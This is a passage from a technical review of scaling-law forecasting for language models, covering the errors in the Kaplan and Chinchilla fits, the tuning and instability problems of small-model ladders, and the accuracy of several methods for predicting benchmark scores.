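| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
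| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size (without decay) | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The first row is closer to 0.88 than to 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally got an exponent of 0.88. They knew their batch size was unsuitable for small models and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

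The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate is still rising. In the 2020 setup it lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. Those models had to train on too much text to get past it, so the best model size for a small compute budget appeared smaller than it was.

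The batch size caused trouble too. With about 524,000 tokens in every update, the best small models got only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected learning rate decay, but it changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The final setup reached an exponent of about 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

These errors affect loss forecasts as well as model sizes. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with an irreducible-loss term to the best result at each compute budget. It extrapolated well for the tuned setup and poorly for the others. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the compute of the largest runs used in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable curve is a sign of good tuning.

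This sign isn't always reliable, though. The loss curve from the imitation of the 2020 setup nearly matches the one from the final setup because two mistakes cancel. Poor settings made the small models' losses too high, and leaving out the last layer made their compute count too low.

### An error in Chinchilla's own fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and one of them was wrong. Two of the methods supported the 20 tokens per parameter that they used for Chinchilla. The third, the direct fit of their loss formula, implied about 70. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports two causes. First, the computer search for the constants stopped too early, because the researchers had averaged the misses over all runs instead of adding them up. The average is a much smaller number, so the search algorithm treated further improvements as negligible. One of the lead authors later confirmed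 this. (The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow error bars.)

The second cause was rounding. The paper rounded the fitted data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Using all the printed constants, which are rounded, raises the predicted loss for Chinchilla from 1.921 to 1.937. This 0.8% difference is four times the error that Marin reported for its largest Delphi run.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. It therefore still supports growing parameters and data equally, but it changes the loss forecasts a lot. It raises the irreducible loss from 1.693 to 1.817. For a model with the parameters and tokens of the largest Llama 3, the original constants predict a loss of 1.812, which is below the refit's minimum for a model of any size.

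### Badly tuned small models

Lourie and colleagues argue that tuning matters more than any other ingredient of a scaling law. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, validated them on models with 67 million to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size they trained models with random combinations of settings and took the best results.

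With 4 combinations per size, there was no visible scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it took 256 to get an accurate one.

Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. A gap of 0.1 bits per character is already a large error for a forecast. If a developer tries four random combinations, the chance that none falls within that gap is 72% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one.

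Poor tuning tends to raise the loss of the smallest runs more than that of the largest, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast loss for the target run too low. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the settings, each change lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats, but neither helped much at the largest budgets.

Other improvements refined a law that was already visible. When Lourie and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each combination of model size and data, the squared error on the test models fell by half. Lowering the learning rate during the run cut the error by 98%. The learning rate schedule therefore matters for forecasting loss, even though it hardly changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

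They also tried six ways of counting parameters, and all six gave a reasonable law. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, because loss changes so little near its minimum that a law can predict it well and still give a poor estimate of the best model size. Careful counting still matters for anyone who uses the same fit to predict loss and to choose model size.

Thorough tuning takes little compute at these sizes. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model. Many developers probably have enough compute for a much better search than they do now.

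### What the ladder barely measures

Even a well-tuned ladder gives little information about the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves were similar near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the irreducible loss makes up 42% of the total loss for a 34-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and 93% for a model of Llama 3's size. The forecaster therefore has to estimate this constant from small runs, where the rest of the loss is larger and changes from run to run, and then rely on it for nearly the whole forecast. More and larger runs help, but only to a point. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs, some of models with billions of parameters,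 and their estimate of the irreducible loss still had a standard error of 0.03.

Uncertainty about the irreducible loss can reverse a design decision. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal signals before each block of computation (pre-norm) with transformers that rescale them after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size they explored. When they fitted each version with its own irreducible loss, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm did better at larger sizes, but when both versions shared one value, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favour pre-norm, which is now standard, partly because its advantage is clearest where there are data. A developer who compared only the extrapolated losses could have chosen post-norm.

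A ladder can also cover too narrow a range of token-to-parameter ratios. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always grow together, so the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* tests how well a law fitted at one ratio predicts results at others.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) concludes that small runs need to cover a range of tokens-per-parameter ratios for a scaling law to extrapolate reliably. At ratios other than those of the small runs, laws with the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and laws with Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained only 50%. This matters less to a developer whose target run has the same ratio as the small runs, but many developers now overtrain their models, which raises the ratio.

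### Loss spikes and changes during the run

Some problems don't show up in the small runs. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was largely a scaled-up version of an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained stably. For about 70,000 updates, the larger run behaved as expected, apart from many more loss spikes. Marin lowered its limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, then capped unusually large updates and tried skipping them. The spikes became milder but didn't stop. After 80,000 updates and 2.7 trillion tokens, they were so bad that Marin had to look for a way to rescue the run.

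Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state helped for only a few thousand updates, and switching to a different optimizer also failed. Marin then changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that a transformer compares to compute how relevant each earlier token is. The loss jumped at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again.

Size alone can't explain the instability, because a trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without QK-Norm. Marin notes that Meta also seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, perhaps because of better settings. Still, a scaling law fitted to stable small runs has no term for instability, so it can predict a large run's loss if the run stays stable, but not whether it will stay stable.

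Marin also changed other parts of the recipe. When it had fewer chips available, it cut the batch size by 6% for about 2,500 updates. It had planned to lower the learning rate over the last 40% of the run, but did so over the last 17%, with new data making up about 30% of the mixture. As with Llama 3, no ladder trained beforehand could have matched this sequence of changes.

In the first attempt at that final phase, training loss suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there, while held-out loss was unaffected. Marin concluded that its shuffling method had probably put related documents close together. A forecaster watching only training loss would have seen a failed prediction when nothing was wrong with the model, which is a good reason to forecast held-out loss. Marin went back 32,000 updates, shuffled the data properly and replaced some of the mathematics in it.

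### Repeated data

A small run rarely uses up the available text, but a large one may have to train on some of it several times. The Chinchilla formula has only one quantity for data, D, so it has no way to represent repeated tokens separately from new ones. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them four times. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give a loss of 1.935 if D is one trillion, which treats repetition as useless, and 1.884 if D is four trillion, which treats it as equal to new text. The two forecasts differ by 2.7%.

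Bryant and Liu point out two other omissions. As the amount of data approaches zero, the formula's loss goes to infinity, although a model that has learned nothing can simply give every token the same probability. The formula also implies that a larger model is always better for a fixed amount of data, when in practice it may memorise the data and do worse on new text. Their replacement is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

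h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

Here D is the number of unique tokens, T is the total number the model sees, including repeats, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, L₀ is about 10.4 nats. The first two terms of h penalize small models and short training. The third penalizes overfitting, and it grows with model size and shrinks as unique data increases. When fresh data is plentiful, h is small and the formula behaves like Chinchilla's.

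Overfitting is easiest to see in a small experiment. When Bryant and Liu trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters, and larger ones did worse.

For language models, they used a public set of runs with repeated data and held out the runs with the most compute. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was about 9%, compared with about 2% on Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs. An earlier formula designed for repeated data had an error of 8%, and the new formula's error was lower than both. Repetition probably doesn't fully explain the Chinchilla formula's large error, because the formula did just as badly on Porian and colleagues' runs, which repeated almost no data.

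A better formula doesn't help much if none of the small runs repeat data, because there is then little data to fit the overfitting term. A developer who expects to run short of text can train some of the small runs several times over a small sample. The developer still has to assume that the penalty for repetition grows in the same way at full size.

### Can other researchers reproduce the fits?

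Readers often can't check a published scaling law for these problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their measurements or models. Most didn't validate their law in any meaningful way. The survey counts what papers disclose, so it doesn't show how many of the fits would replicate. But an outsider can hardly try to replicate a fit without the method or the measurements.

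The survey's own refits suggest that the missing details matter. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer fitted laws to three sets of runs while varying one choice at a time, and every choice they tried affected the result. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted best ratio for large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. When they tried Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the best amount of training data repeatedly came out as a single token.

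The fitted constants can also depend on where the search for them starts. On the data recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, a search that started from the published constants ended almost exactly where it began, even though a wider search found a better fit. A researcher who searched this way could easily have mistaken the result for a successful replication. A wider search doesn't always help, though. On Llama 3's ladder, *Ambiguous Fits* reports a better fit from 32 starting guesses than from 3,125.

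### How much can a careful recipe prevent?

Many of these failures were arguably avoidable. After Porian and colleagues corrected the compute count, the warm-up and the tuning, they used small runs to predict a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, extrapolating to about 23,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Marin's Delphi forecast succeeded with a recipe designed to scale predictably. Some of the mistakes also matter less as ladder runs get larger, because the last layer takes a smaller share of the compute, a fixed warm-up takes a smaller share of the run, and more hyperparameter settings work well.

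The main Chinchilla result is also fairly robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the parameter counts in four ways and found that the key conclusions held despite sizable changes. Systematic errors changed the results most, because they can make the best ratio of tokens to parameters appear to change with compute. This is consistent with the mistakes of Kaplan and colleagues, which were systematic and affected small models most.

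This reply is convincing for errors of counting, tuning and curve fitting. It is weaker for the irreducible loss, which Lourie and colleagues couldn't estimate precisely even from well-tuned small models. Larger ladder runs reduce that uncertainty but use more of the budget the forecast is meant to protect. The reply is also weaker for instability, because although developers can now include QK-Norm from the start, they can't test in advance for a problem that first appears in the target run.

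Developers will also keep changing recipes during a run, because the changes are often worth making. Marin, for example, fixed its faulty shuffling and used cleaner data when it restarted the final phase, and its held-out losses then improved.

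## How are benchmark scores forecast, and how large are the errors?

Researchers have used models that already existed to test several ways of forecasting benchmark scores. The average error is usually between 2 and 5 percentage points, but on a single benchmark it can be under 1 point or over 10. Some methods predict a score in two stages, as Meta did for Llama 3, and others predict it directly from compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The newest methods use the first part of a run to forecast the rest.

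### OLMo's model ladder

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed test of the two-stage method. The targets were two models from the openly released OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The ladder had 16 runs, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 20, 40, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter. Together they used about 3% of the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter target. By the 6ND rule, the extrapolation factor is about 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

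Both targets saw far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, so stage one treats parameters and tokens separately. It uses the Chinchilla formula, but for the loss on each question's correct answer (the task loss), measured in bits per byte. Stage two converts task loss into accuracy with an S-curve. For MMLU, the fitted formulas were

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

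For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first formula gives 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09, or 0.75 bits per byte, and the second turns this into an accuracy of about 51%. The model actually scored about 49%. (The forecast itself was only 0.6 points off. The rest of the gap comes from the rounding of the printed constants.)

Ladder models are often too weak to show where the S-curve levels off. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder runs, plus an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy. This addition is reasonable because a model with zero loss gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so it always chooses that answer.

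The question format also helps. The test computes the model's loss on the text of each option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Small models do better than chance this way, but mostly guess when they have to answer with an option's letter.

The table gives the errors in percentage points for all eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
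|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
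| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error over all eight benchmarks is about 4 points. The paper gives this average in its introduction, but its abstract covers only the first four benchmarks and reports their error as within 2 points (HellaSwag is slightly over, at 2.1). Those four average 1.1 points and the other four average 6.9, so someone who read only the abstract would think the method much more accurate than it is.

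ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta chose for its Llama 3 forecast, was the worst case. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forecast task loss was 7.0% too high, and even with the true task loss, stage two's accuracy forecast would have been off by 7.6% of the actual value. Together, the two stages produced an accuracy forecast that was 16.9%, or 10.4 points, too low. On Social IQa, the two errors seem to have partly cancelled. The accuracy forecast was off by 4.7% when stage two used the true loss, but by only 2.0% when it used the forecast loss, which was itself off by 4.3%.

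The fitted constants suggest why stage one went wrong. For ARC Challenge, the exponent on model size was 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. With an exponent that high, limited model size adds only about 0.04 bits per byte to the predicted loss at 1.3 billion parameters. The formula therefore predicts almost no further gain from size, yet the larger models did improve. Sixteen noisy runs were probably too few to separate the effect of size from that of data.

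### Choosing what to predict in the middle

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing task loss with two other quantities. Ordinary loss on C4, a collection of web text, gave lower average errors than task loss, at about 2 points for the smaller target and 3 for the larger. It cut the ARC Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points. A version of task loss that also accounts for the wrong options did worse, with average errors above 5 points.

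They still recommend task loss, partly because it did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and therefore the least random noise. They also suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of these benchmarks and might not work for others. Both reasons are sensible, but the researchers gave them after seeing the results.

Post-selection can make a method look more accurate than it is. If a forecaster picked the best of the three quantities for each benchmark after seeing the scores, the average error would fall from about 4 points to about 1. Nobody could have made those choices beforehand, and Bhagia and colleagues don't report their results that way.

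Benchmarks with noisy task loss in small runs may be harder to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder run varied over its last ten checkpoints, and compared this with stage two's error on the 7-billion-parameter model. The correlation across ten benchmarks was 0.82, but it falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. They left WinoGrande and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, out of the main results because of noise, although the forecast for BoolQ was only 1.8% off.

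The researchers also forecast MMLU scores in the format where the model picks a letter. The errors were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the small runs couldn't be used to fit stage two. It had to be fit to checkpoints from the target runs, up to almost halfway through one run and a quarter of the way through the other.

### Borrowing the second stage from other models

The runs in Delphi's ladder are also too small to show much change in accuracy. The largest used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and Marin Community reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs. Marin nevertheless forecasts MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores for its larger runs. In stage one, it uses the ladder to predict the log-probabilities of the options on MMLU and the loss per byte on the other two benchmarks. In stage two, it converts these predictions into scores with an S-curve fitted to models from outside the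 suite.

This builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which derived scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any new ones. Like the Llama 2 models in Meta's forecast, public models help show where the S-curve levels off.

As with Llama 2, the forecaster has to assume that the outside models follow the same curve of score against loss as the ladder models. If many of the outside models have seen thousands of exercises in the GSM8K format and the Delphi models haven't, the outside models will probably score higher at the same loss, and the forecast will be too high.

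Marin Community's model card does not report a forecast error for any of the three benchmarks. The success of Delphi's loss forecast supports the first stage, predicting loss, more than the second, predicting benchmark scores from loss.

Another way to get a signal from models that score near zero is to give them part of the help they need to answer. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this method, which cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

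### Predicting an average over many benchmarks

Errors on separate benchmarks can cancel, so an average is easier to forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, relied on this. Theirs is the set of 104 models mentioned earlier, and their loss forecasts for the two large runs were each within 0.7%. To get from loss to benchmarks, they used

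average error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on C4 and the fit supplies ε, k and γ. As loss falls, the share of wrong answers falls too, and each further reduction in loss brings a larger gain.

They started with 46 benchmarks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. The fit used six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. The main target had 6.9 billion parameters and used about 24 times the compute of that largest model. (Gadre and colleagues give the factor as 20 because they count the compute of all six.)

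The forecast of the average error rate was off by 0.05% of its value, or at most 0.05 percentage points. Some of this accuracy must be luck. The same procedure still gave good results for other models, with errors of 0.14% and 2.9% for models trained on two other datasets and 3.6% for a heavily overtrained model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Forecasts for single benchmarks were less accurate. On HellaSwag, the forecasts of the error rate were off by 26% to 82% of its actual value, depending on the training data. If a model got 35% of the questions wrong, an 82% miss would be about 29 percentage points. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the forecasts were off by 14% to 17%.

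Averaging can hide large errors on individual benchmarks. If 17 forecasts each miss by 8 points in random directions, their average will typically miss by about 2 points. The errors no longer cancel if most of the forecasts miss in the same direction, as they might if the target run goes unexpectedly well. An accurate average is useful for comparing two training recipes, but it is little help in predicting any particular skill.

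### Predicting the score directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, whose results on the two coding benchmarks came up in connection with GPT-4, tested their law −log(Q) = A/C^α on ten others too. On multiple-choice benchmarks they first correct the score for guessing:

Q′ = (Q − Q₀)/(1 − Q₀)

Here Q is accuracy and Q₀ is the score from guessing, estimated by training ten tiny models. On a four-option test, a score of 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5. The law has only two constants to fit.

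The simple law had an average error of 2.0 points over all 12 benchmarks, for target runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. Its error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K (5.6 points). The more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points. It was more accurate than the simple law on half of the benchmarks, but its error on GSM8K was 8.1 points.

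Scores don't change much over a factor of 6.7, which makes a small error easier to achieve. In an invented example with an α of 0.15, a score would rise from 50% at the top of the ladder to 59% at the target. An error of 2 points would be about a fifth of that improvement.

### What the filter leaves out

Krajewski and colleagues had a good reason to fit the law only to runs at least 5 points above chance, because the logarithm exaggerates noise in low scores. A few lucky guesses could raise a corrected score from 1% to 2%, which would lower the left-hand side of the law from 4.6 to 3.9. The filter also isn't post-selection, because a forecaster can apply it without knowing the target's score.

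But because of the filter, the results support extending a trend by a factor of 6.7 only once the ladder models have begun to succeed at a task. Like OpenAI's law for HumanEval, the direct law can't predict when a failing model will start to succeed. If no ladder run clears the 5-point bar, there is nothing to fit, and this would probably happen with Delphi's ladder on some benchmarks. On a hard benchmark, the fit also covers less than its nominal range of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, because the filter removes the smaller runs and leaves those near the top.

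Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that reliable extrapolation begins only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks, and write that future work should state this threshold. The training data also matter. When they trained only on C4, which is a poor source of code and mathematics, their models performed at chance on the coding and mathematics benchmarks however much compute they used, though the law still fitted eight other benchmarks.

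### Is one stage better than two?

Krajewski and colleagues compared the direct law with two-stage methods on their own models. The direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.7 for a two-stage forecast with an S-curve and 4.4 for one with a straight line instead. They attribute the larger two-stage errors to compounding, because an error in the predicted log-likelihood carries through to the predicted accuracy.

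Bhagia and colleagues found that merging their two stages into one formula increased the errors on four of the eight benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, the merged formula made accuracy independent of model size, which is clearly wrong.

The difference may come more from the formulas than from the number of stages. Bhagia and colleagues' merged formula had seven constants, and they could fit it only to the final scores of 16 runs. The direct law has two constants, and it was fitted to a longer ladder and used to predict a much nearer target. The comparison also doesn't show one advantage of a two-stage method: its first stage can use runs whose accuracy is still at chance. The direct law can't use such runs, but it is probably the better starting point for a forecaster whose ladder models already do fairly well.

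Krajewski and colleagues extended the law to overtrained models by replacing A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β. They held out the runs with the most compute and those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they tried. The average error on these runs was 1.8 points.

### Problems with written solutions

Multiple-choice questions are convenient, but many of the skills that people care about involve writing something. The work by Schaeffer and colleagues on GSM8K and MATH, described earlier for its test of OpenAI's formula, compares three laws for such benchmarks:

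−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

−log(pass@k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

−log(pass@k) = E + K·(−log G)^κ

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over the benchmark. G is the average probability that the model assigns to a reference solution. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each k.

All three laws forecast the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model about equally well on GSM8K. The compute law's error of about 10% can shift a pass rate by at most about 4 percentage points, and the shift is largest when the true rate is around a third.

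The law based on reference solutions has more stable fitted constants than the other two. Its constants hardly changed when Schaeffer and colleagues used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, while those of the other two laws drifted once the models used more than about 30 to 300 times less. This suggests that the link between G and the pass rate is the same for weak and strong models. However, someone planning a run still has to extrapolate to forecast the target's G before using the law.

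With about 100 attempts per problem, the constant E in the compute law shrinks to nearly zero, and the misleading ceiling that appears with one attempt goes away. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a law for repeated attempts on HumanEval, with an average error of 2.8 points. A forecast for 100 attempts is useful only if someone can check 100 answers and keep the right one.

### Forecasting the rest of a run from its beginning

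In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, that continues a curve of benchmark scores. Its inputs are the scores so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the model being forecast gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. They trained NeuNeu on 144 runs from the DataDecide collection, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested it on other runs. After seeing the first 20% of a run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 points for an S-curve that maps loss to accuracy.

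Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss, but NeuNeu also had an advantage because only NeuNeu uses the run's own early scores. A version of NeuNeu that uses only those scores, without token probabilities, does almost as well as the full version. On ARC Challenge its error was 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the full version and 3.2 for the S-curve.

The average error over 66 tasks is also mostly an average over MMLU. Counting each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a task, along with nine other benchmarks, gives 66 tasks and reproduces the average of 1.99 points. Using each task's average score in the training runs as the prediction would give an error of about 4.1 points by the same count. Many of these models are too small to do much better than guess on MMLU, so their scores vary little. Errors on the other nine benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on HellaSwag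 to 5.3 on BoolQ.

NeuNeu's best feature may be its uncertainty estimates. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of outcomes. It also worked on larger Pythia models and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, where the S-curve's error was about four times as high as on familiar models. But NeuNeu can only forecast the rest of a run that has already started. The extrapolation factor is at most 5, so a developer has to complete at least a fifth of the target run before getting a forecast.

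Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for a better intermediate metric for forecasting accuracy from compute. They give the model an expert's worked solution and record measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 candidate metrics. For each benchmark, they keep the metric whose early values best predict its slightly later values.

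This method was tested on a single training run, that of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. It used the first 80,000 updates to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. Its average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on ordinary loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. Its errors ranged from 0.1 points on MMLU to 6.9 on OpenBookQA.

Patel and colleagues overstate their method's accuracy when they write that it is comparable even where another does best. On ARC-Easy, it missed by 4.9 points, while ordinary loss missed by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, the compute curve was almost exactly right. The new metrics were the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks, and their average is better because they avoid the largest misses, such as ordinary loss's 13-point error on ARC Challenge. The test also appears to use the metric's measured value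 at the end of training, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Patel and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the trends hold across models of different sizes, so the method isn't ready to replace a ladder.

### Do errors grow with the extrapolation factor?

The table compares the methods. Errors are in percentage points, with the range over single benchmarks in brackets where there is one.

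| Method | Inputs | Formula | Extrapolation factor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo ladder, 7B target (Bhagia and colleagues) | Parameters and tokens, then task loss | Chinchilla formula, then S-curve | about 80 | 3.8 (0.6 to 10.4) |
| OLMo ladder, 13B target | The same | The same | about 200 | 4.2 (0.3 to 11.1) |
| Delphi (Marin Community) | Compute, then log-probability or loss per byte | Scaling law, then S-curve from outside models | about 300 | No figure on the model card |
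| Average of 17 benchmarks (Gadre and colleagues) | Compute and tokens per parameter, then loss on C4 | Scaling law, then exponential | about 24 | Under 0.1 to under 3, depending on the training data |
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute | Power law for log accuracy | up to 6.7 | 2.0 (0.5 to 5.6) |
| Written solutions (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Compute | Power law for log pass rate, plus a constant | about 100 | At most about 4, on GSM8K |
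| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | First 20% of the run | Neural network | up to 5 | 2.0 (0.5 to 5.3) |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Early checkpoints and expert solutions | Power law | about 18 | 2.4 (0.1 to 6.9) |

The methods with the smallest factors tend to have the smallest errors, but the rows differ in too many other ways to show whether the factor is the reason. Tests that change the factor and keep the method the same are better evidence, and in those tests errors generally grow with the factor. When Gadre and colleagues left their 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the gap to the target grew from a factor of about 24 to about 280, and the error in the average rose from 0.05% to 10.6% of its value. Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern for loss.

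Errors grew less with the OLMo ladder. Moving from the smaller target to the larger raised the error on six of the eight benchmarks, but the average error rose by only 0.4 points. Bhagia and colleagues also used the ladder to forecast the scores of a model with 32 billion parameters, an extrapolation by a factor of nearly 600. The errors were higher overall, but within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

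The size of the error often depended more on the benchmark than on how far the forecast extrapolated. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, so that the forecast extrapolated by a factor of at least 1,000, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% to about 12% of the score, or roughly 6 points. This was still smaller than the error on ARC Challenge with the full ladder.

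## Why are benchmark scores harder to forecast than loss?

Loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct text. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong option, which is much harder to predict. On benchmarks that require a written answer, small models often score zero, which leaves no trend to extend. Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't remove these difficulties. They probably help explain why forecasts from OLMo's ladder of small models missed by less than 1 point on one benchmark and by more than 10 on another.

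### From likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation behind a multiple-choice score to find where it stops being predictable. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Exponentiate it to get a probability.
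3. Divide that by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

The wrong options come in only at the third step. The table follows an invented question with four options through the calculation.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
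| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Probability of each other option | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 43% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.20, twice the smaller model's, so its loss on that answer is lower. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose even more. A forecaster who predicted the 0.20 exactly could not have known from that alone that the model would answer incorrectly.

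This can easily happen with real models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. A larger model is probably better at recognising what kind of phrase the question calls for, which would make every plausible option more likely. But even among questions where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

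They measured the effect on five families of openly released models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between training compute and the result of each step, across the models and checkpoints in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always gave a better result.

On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step made no difference, because exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models. At the third step, the proportion fell to about 40%, and marking the answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

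A low correlation doesn't always mean a large forecast error. If every model in a family gets a question right, the score on that question has no correlation with compute but is very easy to forecast. The drop in correlation at the last step therefore somewhat overstates the problem. The drop at the third step is better evidence, because a share can keep rising after the model starts getting the question right.

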